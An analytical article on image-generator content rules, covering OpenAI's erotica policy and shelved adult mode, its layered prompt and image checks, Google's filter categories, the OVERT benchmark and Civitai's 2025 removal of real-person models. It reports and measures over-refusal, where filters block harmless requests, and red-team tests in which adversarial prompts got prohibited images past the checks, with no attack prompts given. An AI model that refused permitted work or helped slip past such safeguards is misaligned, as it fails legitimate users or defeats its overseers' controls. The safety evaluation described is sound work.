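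OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) sets out the rules that followed. Users could make pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out. OpenAI generally allowed violence in fiction and art, and it allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts. But the generator refused to imitate the style of a living artist, and at launch nobody could edit uploaded photographs of children. OpenAI hardly changed its rules on sex and still aimed to prevent all erotic imagery, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

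Two OpenAI documents now set the limits. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid users from engaging in sexual violence, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), any sexualisation of people under 18 and exposing minors to sexual content, along with other harms such as weapons development. They do not list erotica about consenting adults. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models should behave, excludes erotica in images, text and audio. An adult who asks ChatGPT for an erotic picture of a fictional adult therefore breaks none of the listed rules for users, but the model should still decline.

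The Model Spec makes exceptions for science, history, news, art and other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate. Whether ChatGPT may draw a naked adult therefore depends on what the picture is for. An anatomical illustration, a nude in the style of an old master or a news picture with visible injuries can qualify, but a picture meant to arouse cannot. OpenAI draws a similar line in the free classifier it offers other developers. OpenAI's *Moderation* defines "sexual" content as material meant to cause sexual excitement or promote sexual services, and excludes sex education and wellness.

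A rule based on purpose is hard to apply to pictures. The Model Spec illustrates its rule with two written exchanges. In one, the assistant should explain what happens during intercourse, and in the other, it should answer a request for a "steamy" story with a non-explicit version. Neither example helps much with a painted nude, which can look the same whether the user wants it for a class or for arousal. In practice, the automated checks decide such cases one by one.

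Developers and users cannot override the erotica rule, but OpenAI can, and it can set different rules for different ages. The ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is one of a few principles that OpenAI applies to every use of its models. The company could therefore permit erotica for adults without changing its other rules, and for a while it planned to.

### Whether to refuse lawful erotica

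OpenAI raised the question in May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec. Jang told the US broadcaster NPR that people should have as much control as possible, as long as they didn't break the law or violate anyone's rights, according to the extract in Reason, a libertarian magazine. She ruled out deepfakes entirely. In the same interview, which Michigan Public (2024) also carried, she said nudity and sexuality matter to some users' creative work. Tiffany Li, a University of San Francisco law professor who has studied deepfakes, called the aim admirable but thought the harm might outweigh the benefit.

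In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, in line with a principle to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned this "adult mode" for December, moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March shelved it with no new date. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, advisers feared that explicit chats would encourage unhealthy emotional attachment, some staff doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for little profit.

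The plan seems never to have included pictures. According to Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*, adults who passed an age check would have been able to get explicit text, but not explicit images, audio or video. The worry about emotional attachment is about conversation and has little to do with a single picture, but other objections apply to images at least as strongly.

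One is age. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the software mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. It also puts the number of under-age users at 100 million a week. If the error rate held for all of them, some 12 million minors a week would have had access to Adult Mode. Identity documents would be more reliable, but many adults would not want to hand them over to look at erotica.

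Training is also a problem. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's engineers trained models on datasets with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which proved hard to filter out. An image generator would probably have a similar problem. It would have to learn from sexual content to draw lawful erotica well, and it can already draw children, so the company would depend more heavily on its filters to stop it from combining the two.

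Consent is the objection specific to pictures, because a viewer can't tell from a photorealistic nude whether the person in it exists. This is much less of a problem for a written story about an invented person.

One argument for allowing erotica is liberty, since the material is lawful for adults in many countries. Another is that refusing it may achieve little, because smaller and less scrutinised companies already serve this market, as The Next Web points out. If those companies also check less carefully for age and consent, OpenAI's refusals may send people with lawful requests to tools that allow unlawful ones too.

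These arguments support different rules for different pictures. The consent problem is a good reason to keep refusing photorealistic erotica. It is a much weaker reason to refuse drawings and paintings of invented adults, where the main obstacles to allowing them are age checks and what the model would have to learn. OpenAI's current rule doesn't distinguish between the two, except through its exception for art.

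On 6 September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content still applied. OpenAI had said in March that it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. The usage policies that took effect in November did not introduce an adult mode either.

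### One request, from prompt to account review

OpenAI's current image generator is ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes its checks. Suppose a life-drawing teacher asks for a charcoal study of a nude adult to show a class how to shade a back. The rules allow this as art, but it is close enough to what they prohibit that every check matters.

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives anything. If it finds a violation, it refuses. Because it reads the whole request, it can take the drawing class into account, where a simple word filter would react to "nude".
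2. A safety monitor then checks everything that goes into the generator. The monitor is a separate model that OpenAI trained to reason about its policies, and it can read both text and pictures. It also considers an uploaded picture together with the prompt, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can add up to a malicious edit. If the teacher had uploaded a photograph of a student, the request ought to stop here.
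3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The monitor inspects the finished picture before the teacher sees it. It may have turned out more explicit than the teacher wanted, or the model in it may look under 18.
5. OpenAI continues to monitor use after the picture has gone out, and it can act against the account.

OpenAI describes this later review most fully for biological weapons, where automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing misuse and sometimes suspend accounts. For other subjects, OpenAI warns in its usage policies that anyone who breaks the rules may lose access, and it offers an appeal.

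The penalties for child sexual content are more definite. According to OpenAI's 2025 addendum, the company compares uploads with known abuse images, rejects and reports confirmed matches, and bans the account. OpenAI announced further measures in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A user who asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children now gets a warning, a referral to specialist help and a 24-hour suspension, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Repeat offenders risk permanent removal.

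Each picture also carries metadata recording its origin and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. These can help people establish later that an AI system made the picture, but they don't prevent harmful pictures from being made.

### How much each layer adds

The layers are useful together only if one catches what another misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test of this for the previous version. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures and let the generator finish every picture. An AI grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. It then worked out which of the prohibited pictures the prompt check and the image check would have stopped. It did the same for the generator's "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request first, and repeated the prompts there to collect enough prohibited pictures.

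| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited pictures that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prohibited pictures that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Prohibited pictures that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

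In standard mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 prohibited pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of those, leaving 27. The image check's miss rate was 12.7% and the prompt check's was 22.8%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss about 2.9% of the prohibited pictures. They actually missed 3.9%, which means the two checks tend to miss some of the same pictures, but fewer than one might expect of two systems that enforce the same policy.

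In both modes, a little under 0.9% of all the pictures were prohibited and got past both checks. The thinking mode made far fewer prohibited pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. The checks caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures it did make, perhaps because it had already avoided the obvious cases.

### Results by category

For version 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts that all aimed at a prohibited picture, and sorted each attempt into one of three outcomes. "Safe generation" means the system made a picture within the rules anyway. "Unsafe generation blocked" means the checks stopped the attempt and the user would have seen no picture. "Unsafe generation presented" means the system made a prohibited picture and no check caught it.

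The table gives the results for the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The last column leaves out the safe pictures and shows what share of the other attempts the checks stopped.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Share of the rest stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
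| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

The last column comes from a simple division:

share stopped = blocked ÷ (blocked + shown)

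For sexual content this is 89.1 ÷ (89.1 + 0.52), or about 99.4%. For wrongdoing it is 10.2 ÷ (10.2 + 2.86), or about 78%. Few prompts in either category led to a prohibited picture being shown (0.52% and 2.86%), but the wrongdoing figure is small largely because most of those prompts produced harmless pictures without any block. Among the rest, the checks failed more than one time in five.

A likely reason is that a monitor can detect nudity, whereas a picture that helps someone commit a crime may consist of ordinary objects, labels and text. OpenAI may also have put more work into blocking sexual content, as Stable Diffusion's developers did.

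The 99.4% probably slightly overstates how well the sexual-content filters work, because it counts prompts the system refused before making a picture, and some of those might have produced something harmless. Only one in ten sexual prompts gave a safe picture, compared with more than seven in ten in every other category. The sexual prompts may have been more blatant, or the checks may refuse more readily when sex comes up. The three outcomes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

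The percentages are based on small counts. They are consistent with one of 193 sexual prompts and seven of 245 wrongdoing prompts producing a prohibited picture that got through. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. The difference between 99.4% and 78% is much too large to be chance, but the exact figures could easily have been different.

For the same reason, the test doesn't establish that version 2.5 is safer than 2.0. The share of sexual prompts that led to a prohibited picture fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, but this was a fall from four pictures to one. OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which they gave different results. Even if 2.5 corrected three failures and introduced none, there would be a one-in-four probability of all three differences favoring the same version by chance. OpenAI found no statistically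 significant fall in prohibited pictures shown, either overall or in any category. The rate for wrongdoing was slightly higher with 2.5 than with 2.0.

OpenAI wrote the prompts to defeat the system, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users see prohibited pictures. They also depend on the choice of prompts. Version 2.0 let through 0.9% in the April test and 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline for 2.5. An automatic grader assigned the labels, and it makes mistakes.

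A persistent user could be more likely to get a prohibited picture than these per-prompt rates suggest. At a rate of 0.52%, a user would need about 133 independent sexual prompts to have an even chance of getting at least one. That many attempts on one account should be easy to notice, so the later review matters even when the filters are good.

Outside testers still obtained prohibited sexual and violent images from ChatGPT in 2026, according to a June BBC report carried by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards after investigating, and that it combines several layers of protection with automated and human review. The report predates ChatGPT Images 2.5. Independent evidence is valuable because nearly all the figures on OpenAI's system come from OpenAI, whose usage policies forbid "unsolicited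 safety testing".

### The cost of an extra layer

A company can always reduce the number of prohibited pictures by refusing more requests, but this can also block allowed ones. OpenAI measured this trade-off in its March 2025 addendum. It tested the GPT-4o generator with only the filters on prompts and finished pictures, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests. It measured the share of results that were safe and the share of allowed requests that the system served. A perfect system would score 1 on both.

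| Test prompts | Safe results: filters only | Safe results: with chat refusals | Allowed requests served: filters only | Allowed requests served: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Human testers, erotic content only | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
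| Human testers, violent, abusive or hateful content only | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.795 |

The human testers were outside specialists OpenAI had asked to get around its safeguards. On their prompts, chat refusals raised the share of safe results from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the share of allowed requests served from 0.941 to 0.856. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, that would be 16 fewer prohibited results and 85 more wrongful refusals.

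For erotic content, the extra layer prevented eight prohibited results per thousand but also blocked 28 allowed requests. For violent, abusive or hateful content, it prevented 38 and blocked 122. OpenAI had just decided to allow a lot of fictional violence, so the chat model probably received many requests that were only just allowed and easy to misjudge.

On realistic scenarios, the chat refusals made almost no difference, with about three fewer prohibited results and three more wrongful refusals per thousand. Most people seldom ask for anything close to what is prohibited. Over-refusal mainly affects people who have good reasons to ask, such as medical illustrators, horror writers and the life-drawing teacher. OpenAI drew the realistic set from across its safety categories and meant it to represent actual use, but the system produced a slightly larger share of unsafe results on it than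 on the testers' prompts.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards give no comparable figure for allowed requests, because they test only prompts that aim at prohibited pictures. They show that few of those pictures get through, but not how many lawful ones the system refuses. The best outside evidence is GPT Image 2's very low refusal rate in IMPLICIT-Bench. But in *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API, even with moderation set to "low", rejected requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT.

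OpenAI deliberately accepted many mistaken refusals when it built a classifier in 2025 to stop users from editing photographs of children. In a test of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photographs of children, but about a fifth of the images it labelled "child" showed something else, often a young-looking adult. Preventing an adult from editing a holiday photograph does little harm compared with the abuse the rule is meant to prevent.

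A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Technopolis News reports that in early tests with partner companies, OpenAI's new detector for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer pictures and caught just as many abusive ones. If an older tool flagged 100 pictures, 30 of them abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find all 30. Human reviewers would have 22 harmless pictures to look through instead of 70.

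## Google's image filters: weapons, drugs and other banned objects

Google sells its image generators to businesses that build them into their own apps, so it publishes unusual detail about what its filters check. The filters have separate categories for sexual content, hate and violence, but none for weapons or drugs. However, an older Google system could score every prompt for both, and users of at least one design tool are told that it may block pictures of either.

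### What the filters check

Google's current generators belong to its Gemini family. Google Cloud lists 13 categories of content that the filters can block, each with numerical codes that developers can use to find out why a request failed.

| Where the check applies | Categories |
|---|---|
| Prompt and finished picture | Child, celebrity, celebrity or child, hate, sexual, violence, prohibited content, other |
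| Prompt only | Dangerous content, personal information, toxic, vulgar |
| Finished picture only | People or faces |

Some of these names are misleading. "Child" covers any picture of a child that the developer's settings don't allow, even an innocent one, and "celebrity" covers only photorealistic pictures. A rifle or a cannabis leaf has no category of its own. Google would presumably block a rifle under the code for violence or dangerous content, but it is hard to guess which code it would use for a cannabis leaf.

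Developers can adjust some of the filters. With Imagen, Google's previous family of image models, they could choose among four levels of strictness, the loosest called "block none", according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. They could also allow pictures of everyone, only adults or nobody. Google planned to shut Imagen down as early as June 2026 and told developers to move to Gemini. APIYI, a company that resells access to Gemini, lists four adjustable categories for Gemini's pictures: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Developers can't turn off protections against core harms, such as child abuse. Neither set of controls has a separate setting for weapons or drugs, so the maker of a hunting game can't allow guns without loosening a broader filter.

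According to Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a blocked prompt produced an error message about "sensitive words". If the filter blocked a finished picture, Imagen left it out, so a developer who asked for four pictures might get two. The response included a reason only if the developer had switched that option on. Google did not charge for the missing pictures.

When the Gemini model itself declines, the response carries the code STOP instead of a safety code, so an app that checks only for safety codes could mistake the refusal for a success. APIYI tells its customers that their software has to detect such failures and explain them to users.

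### The list that names weapons and drugs

The design tool's help page, *Content Policy*, lists 12 categories in which the tool may block a flagged picture. They include "Firearms & Weapons" and "Illicit Drugs", and the others cover pornography, violence, war, hate, vulgar language, toxic content, health, politics, religion and "Death, Harm & Tragedy". Imagen's documentation uses the same 12 names. The help page doesn't mention Google, but the list almost certainly comes from Imagen, because two companies are unlikely to have come up with "Death, Harm & Tragedy" independently.

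In Imagen, though, the 12 names were labels for scoring content. Developers could get a score for how confident the system was that a prompt or picture belonged to each category, but Google warned that it did not filter on all of them. For example, it scored pictures for health but never blocked any for it. The design tool's help page lists all 12 as possible reasons for a block, so either the tool bans more than Google did or the page describes bans that the tool doesn't enforce.

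Google did not say whether a high weapons score alone could block a picture. Developers could not easily find out, because Imagen returned scores only for pictures that passed.

These labels can be broad. Google's *Moderate text* describes a classifier for written documents that shares eight of the 12 names. Its weapons category covers any mention of knives, guns, ammunition or holsters, and its drugs category includes the medicinal use of cannabis. The score measures how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how harmful it is. In Google's own example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", so a museum catalogue and a death threat could both score high for weapons.

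Filters from some other companies seem to react to single words. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright* compares generators from 11 companies on Scenario's platform. ByteDance's Seedance video models are strict on violence and weapons, and a word such as "blade" or "axe" can block a clip. Kling V3, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, may block a harmless scene because of the word "explosion", then accept the same prompt the next time. Scenario ranks Gemini as the most restrictive image model on its platform, but mostly for brands, famous characters, real people and graphic content. Flux 2 filters less by default.

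These impressions come from customers' use, and a controlled test might rank the models differently. Scenario also finds that a prompt blocked by one model often passes on another, so a customer who is refused an image of an axe may be able to get it from another model on the same site.

### Five things a ban may aim at

A ban on objects can target depictions of an object in themselves, threats or glorification, advertisements for illegal sales, usable instructions, or forged documents. The evidence of harm is much stronger for some of these than for others.

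One possible aim of blocking pictures of guns or syringes is to protect viewers, since such a picture might distress someone or make the object look attractive to a child. Films and photographs can do the same, so it would be hard to attribute any harm to generated pictures specifically. An object detector suits this aim best, because the rule depends only on whether the object is in the picture.

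Detectors still make mistakes. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system flagged a student with a bag of Doritos at a Baltimore County high school, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the police came anyway. A filter on an image generator works with different material, and when it makes a mistake, usually the only consequence is that someone doesn't get a picture.

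**Threats and glorification.** A threat causes fear and takes up police time even if nobody means to carry it out. In September 2026, a wave of AI-generated pictures and videos showed the Cat in the Hat, the children's book character, lurking outside American schools. Some captions threatened particular schools and students (Jacksonville Today, *AI-generated 'Cat in the Hat' sparks school safety warnings*, 2026). Florida police found no credible threat but sent extra deputies to schools (WFTV, *Bizarre AI school threat trend prompts warning from Florida law enforcement*, 2026). More than ten juveniles were arrested nationwide, according to FOX 4's *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas*.

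A weapons filter might not catch a faked message that threatens violence. In October, police in Hillsborough County, Florida, arrested a 15-year-old girl on suspicion of using AI to fake a screenshot in which her former boyfriend threatened to shoot at his school. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *15岁少女用AI修图* (2026) that investigators cleared the boy within a day and that the girl faced up to 15 years in prison.

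The harm from glorification is harder to trace. A picture that presents a mass killer as a hero might encourage an imitator, but investigators could prove this only if they knew what the attacker had seen and how much it influenced the attack. Detecting a gun in a picture also doesn't show whether the picture is a tribute or a news illustration.

**Illegal sales.** An advertisement for illegal goods can connect a buyer with a seller, or defraud a buyer if the goods don't exist. A generator is more useful for fraud, since a dealer who has the goods can photograph them. By one count, only 14 of 23,947 harmful models shared online concerned drugs and regulated goods. This is weak evidence of low demand, because ordinary models can already draw a pill or a pistol. A licensed shop's advertisement could show the same pistol, so the price, contact details and place of sale are better evidence of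 whether a sale is legal, and the site that carries the listing is better placed to check them.

A diagram could teach someone how to make a weapon or a drug. The danger is in the information, so a rule against such diagrams has to work differently from a rule against showing objects. OpenAI has such a rule for biological weapons, adapted from the safety policy it already applied to text.

OpenAI tested how much biological information its two GPT-Image-2.5 models could reveal by having them draw answers to questions it uses to test the biological capabilities of language models. Each picture had to contain written reasoning and a final answer, but OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability, but OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Its safety monitor checks every uploaded and generated picture against the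 biological policy and stops the generation if it finds a violation. OpenAI considers the monitor about as accurate as its equivalent for text, but has published no accuracy figures for either in the system card.

A rule like this should allow a cartoon virus or a photograph of a laboratory, but might block a plain page of text. A detector trained to find laboratory equipment would wrongly block the photograph and miss a banned page of text. Applying the rule correctly requires reading the image and understanding its subject, which is much harder than recognising a gun.

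This kind of check is becoming more important as generators get better at diagrams. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, makes more accurate infographics. OpenAI's checks already failed most often on the general category of wrongdoing. These tests measure what a model can draw and don't show whether anyone has hurt somebody by following a generated diagram.

Among banned objects, the evidence of crime is clearest for forged documents. A convincing fake scan of a passport can let a criminal open a bank account under a false name and launder money through it. In February 2026 Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website called OnlyFake, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit identity-document fraud. His customers used the site to make at least 10,000 fake documents between about 2021 and 2024, according to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's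 Office for the Southern District of New York. The site offered driver's licences from every US state and passports from about 56 other countries, and customers could buy up to 1,000 documents at a time. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million.

It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Prosecutors did not mention AI in their announcement. Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, reports that Nazarenko began by editing scans by hand, which could take a week for one good document. He then made templates and a website that filled in customers' details automatically, and added generative AI later. The service charged about $15 a document. Ordinary automation may account for much of that fall in cost.

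Criminal law stopped OnlyFake after about three years. Nazarenko ran the site and had no reason to refuse customers. Cox also reports that OnlyFake inspired copycats and that the FBI shut down some of its competitors, so closing one site was not enough to stop such services.

Lenders also worry about forgeries. The fraud chief of Experian, a credit-reporting company, calls AI-made documents "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*, 2026). Experian sells fraud-detection services, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning.

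An object detector can recognise a passport but can't distinguish a forgery from a film prop or a sample for training bank staff. Still, a broad ban is easier to defend for passports than for guns, because few people have a lawful need for a realistic passport with invented details.

### One rifle, four requests

If four people ask an image generator for the same rifle, an object detector would give all four pictures the same label. Any difference in treatment must come from something other than that label.

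| Request | Possible harm | What a check would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier holding the rifle in a trench, for a war history | Little, unless it upsets a young reader | The historical setting and the audience |
| The rifle from several angles, for a game design | Little, unless the drawing includes working construction details | Whether any technical information is usable |
| The rifle outside a named school, with a threatening message | Fear, a police response, a closed school | The message, the real school and the intended recipient |
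| The rifle on a plain background with a price, for a sales listing | An illegal sale or a fraud | The seller's licence, the buyer and the local law |

A filter that reads the whole prompt can probably allow the first two and stop the third. It might still miss a threat whose words appear only in a later post's caption, because the generator's provider never sees that caption. The sales listing is the hardest to judge because a licensed dealer and an illegal one could send the same request.

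Better object detection would not solve this. In an invented example, people make 10,000 requests for pictures of rifles, and 10 of these are threats. A perfect rifle detector blocks all 10,000, so

share of blocked requests that are threats = 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1%

The other 9,990 people get no picture, even though the detector identifies rifles correctly. Suppose a filter that evaluates the whole request catches 8 of the 10 threats and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests. It would block about 108 requests, of which 8 (about 7%) would be threats. It would let two more threats through than the detector does, but wrongly refuse nearly 9,900 fewer people.

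### How often filters refuse harmless requests

OVERT, the test by Cheng and colleagues, shows how well real systems make such distinctions. It has no separate category for weapons or drugs, but its prompts about illegal activities and violence cover much of the same ground. Cheng and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote the requests directly.
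2. Gemini removed any requests it considered harmful. People then checked 100 per category, and in every category they agreed that more than 92% of the requests Gemini had passed were harmless.
3. Cheng and colleagues kept the requests that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. This left 4,600 in nine categories, from which they drew 200 per category for the main test.
4. Gemini rewrote each of these 1,800 requests as a harmful one, and 1,785 harmful requests remained after another round of checks.

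Average refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 2% to 52% across the systems. Google's Imagen 3 refused 29%. The next table gives the refusal rates for harmless requests and their harmful counterparts in three categories.

| System | Illegal activities: harmless | Illegal activities: harmful | Violence: harmless | Violence: harmful | Sexual: harmless | Sexual: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
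| Imagen 3 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 32.5% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 42.5% | 48.7% | 15.0% | 53.5% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT website | 74.0% | 67.0% | 34.0% | 69.0% | 36.5% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 72.5% | 58.4% | 86.5% | 97.0% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The four systems with working filters refused nearly all the harmful requests for sexual content and far fewer of the harmless ones, but they refused harmful and harmless requests about illegal activities at similar rates. Imagen 3 refused harmful requests about illegal activities only 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 32 points for sexual content. FLUX1.1 Pro refused the harmless requests about illegal activities more often than the harmful ones, by a margin too large to be chance. The ChatGPT website also refused the harmless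 ones more often, but that difference could be due to chance because Cheng and colleagues tested only 100 requests per category there.

Cheng and colleagues report the results of two paired requests about heroin. The one labelled harmless, a video game scene in which the player plans smuggling routes, was refused, while the one labelled harmful, a realistic scene of people planning such routes in a warehouse, was allowed. They take this as a sign of critical flaws in the filters. But the second scene could appear in a crime film, and it is hard to see whom it would hurt. Some of the apparent failures on illegal activities may therefore reflect the test's broad definition of harm.

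The rates don't describe everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause refusals. They also set FLUX1.1 Pro's filter to its strictest level. Newer systems may handle context better, but the high refusal rate of Google's Nano Banana 2 in IMPLICIT-Bench suggests that over-refusal hasn't disappeared.

### The case for a broad ban

Broad bans are easier to defend at a small company than at Google or OpenAI, which already run models that can read a whole request. Checking for a gun takes less computing than working out why someone wants a picture of one, and a small company may have neither the staff to write detailed policies nor a model that can apply them.

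Young users are another reason for caution. A company that can't reliably tell children from adults may prefer to treat everyone as a child, particularly in an app for schools. Cheng and colleagues suspect that DALL·E 3 was stricter on the ChatGPT website than through the API because the website served a broader public. Advertisers may also not want to appear beside guns or drugs, even in a harmless picture. Schools and advertisers are good reasons for stricter settings in particular products, but a developer can offer those settings without imposing them on other users, such as military historians.

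National laws also differ. Cannabis is legal for adults in some countries and illegal in others, as are some forms of advertising for alcohol, tobacco and guns. With one strict rule, a company doesn't have to track these differences, but it applies the most restrictive country's standards everywhere.

A broad ban prevents little harm, because someone who wants to threaten a school can find a photograph of a rifle in seconds. The best argument for the ban may be that a refusal is only a small inconvenience, since a history teacher can find a photograph just as quickly. The ban most affects game designers, who need pictures of rifles that don't exist yet.

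## Civitai: stricter rules at a model-sharing site and where the models went

Unlike OpenAI and Google, a site that shares open-weight models can't check what people make with them on their own computers, but it can refuse to host a file. Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, tightened its rules twice in spring 2025. Other people had already copied many of its files, so the case shows what a hub can achieve by removing files that are also stored elsewhere.

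### What Civitai hosts

Civitai opened in 2022 and had about three million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected the records of 231,252 models on the site. Only 9,948 could generate images on their own. The other 221,304 were add-ons, small files that change the images an existing model produces.

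The usual kind of add-on is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the tables themselves, whereas a LoRA leaves them as they are and adds a correction to each:

W_new = W + B × A

W is the original table, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose numbers are set during training. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, the correction needs only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The file is therefore small and takes little computing power to make, and a user can add several corrections to one model, such as one for a drawing style and another for a character.

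Much of this is harmless hobby work. Half the models on Civitai were labelled "character" and a third "anime". But about 15% of the add-ons imitated a real person, and the share of the site's pictures that Civitai rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people, nearly all on Civitai, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some were world-famous, and others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

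Civitai had always banned non-consensual pornography, but it allowed models of real people and models of explicit acts. Maiberg (2025), who followed online groups that make such pornography, reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that people combined the two kinds of model on their own computers. This earlier ban covered pictures on the site, but most of the harm came from models people downloaded.

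Civitai also runs a market where users offer small sums for work they want done. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most were for a LoRA, which gives the buyer a reusable tool instead of a single picture. Nearly half were for sexual content, at an average price of $6. Users asked for a real person's likeness in 323 requests, 289 of them for a woman's. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but a buyer can use a LoRA for purposes not stated in the request.

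In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for real people. Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote their paper.

### The rules of 2025 and the payment firms

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, several bodily fetishes and guns pointed at people. It also stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Payment processors, which handle card payments for websites, had pressed for changes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

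Civitai told its users that the new rules had "opened some doors" but that the payment processors had still decided against the site. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site lost card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy its currency or start a membership.

The day before the cut-off, Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people. The ban covered innocent pictures too, even fan art of a film character, such as Indiana Jones, with the actor's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had become law that week, and the European Union's AI Act. It also called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the work had to be finished within the week. The payment firms were probably the more important reason, since the American act concerns intimate pictures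 and gives no reason to delete ordinary fan art.

Civitai enforced this ban much faster than the August 2024 ban. When Maiberg searched the site a few days later, the models he looked for were gone. This may be because a hub can neglect its own rule with few consequences but can't stay in business for long without card payments.

Other suppliers have used the same leverage. OctoML, which provided Civitai's computing, had already ended its contract with the site after press reports about sexual images of children, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, a rival site, Tensor.Art, later restricted pornography and celebrity models, also because of payment processors.

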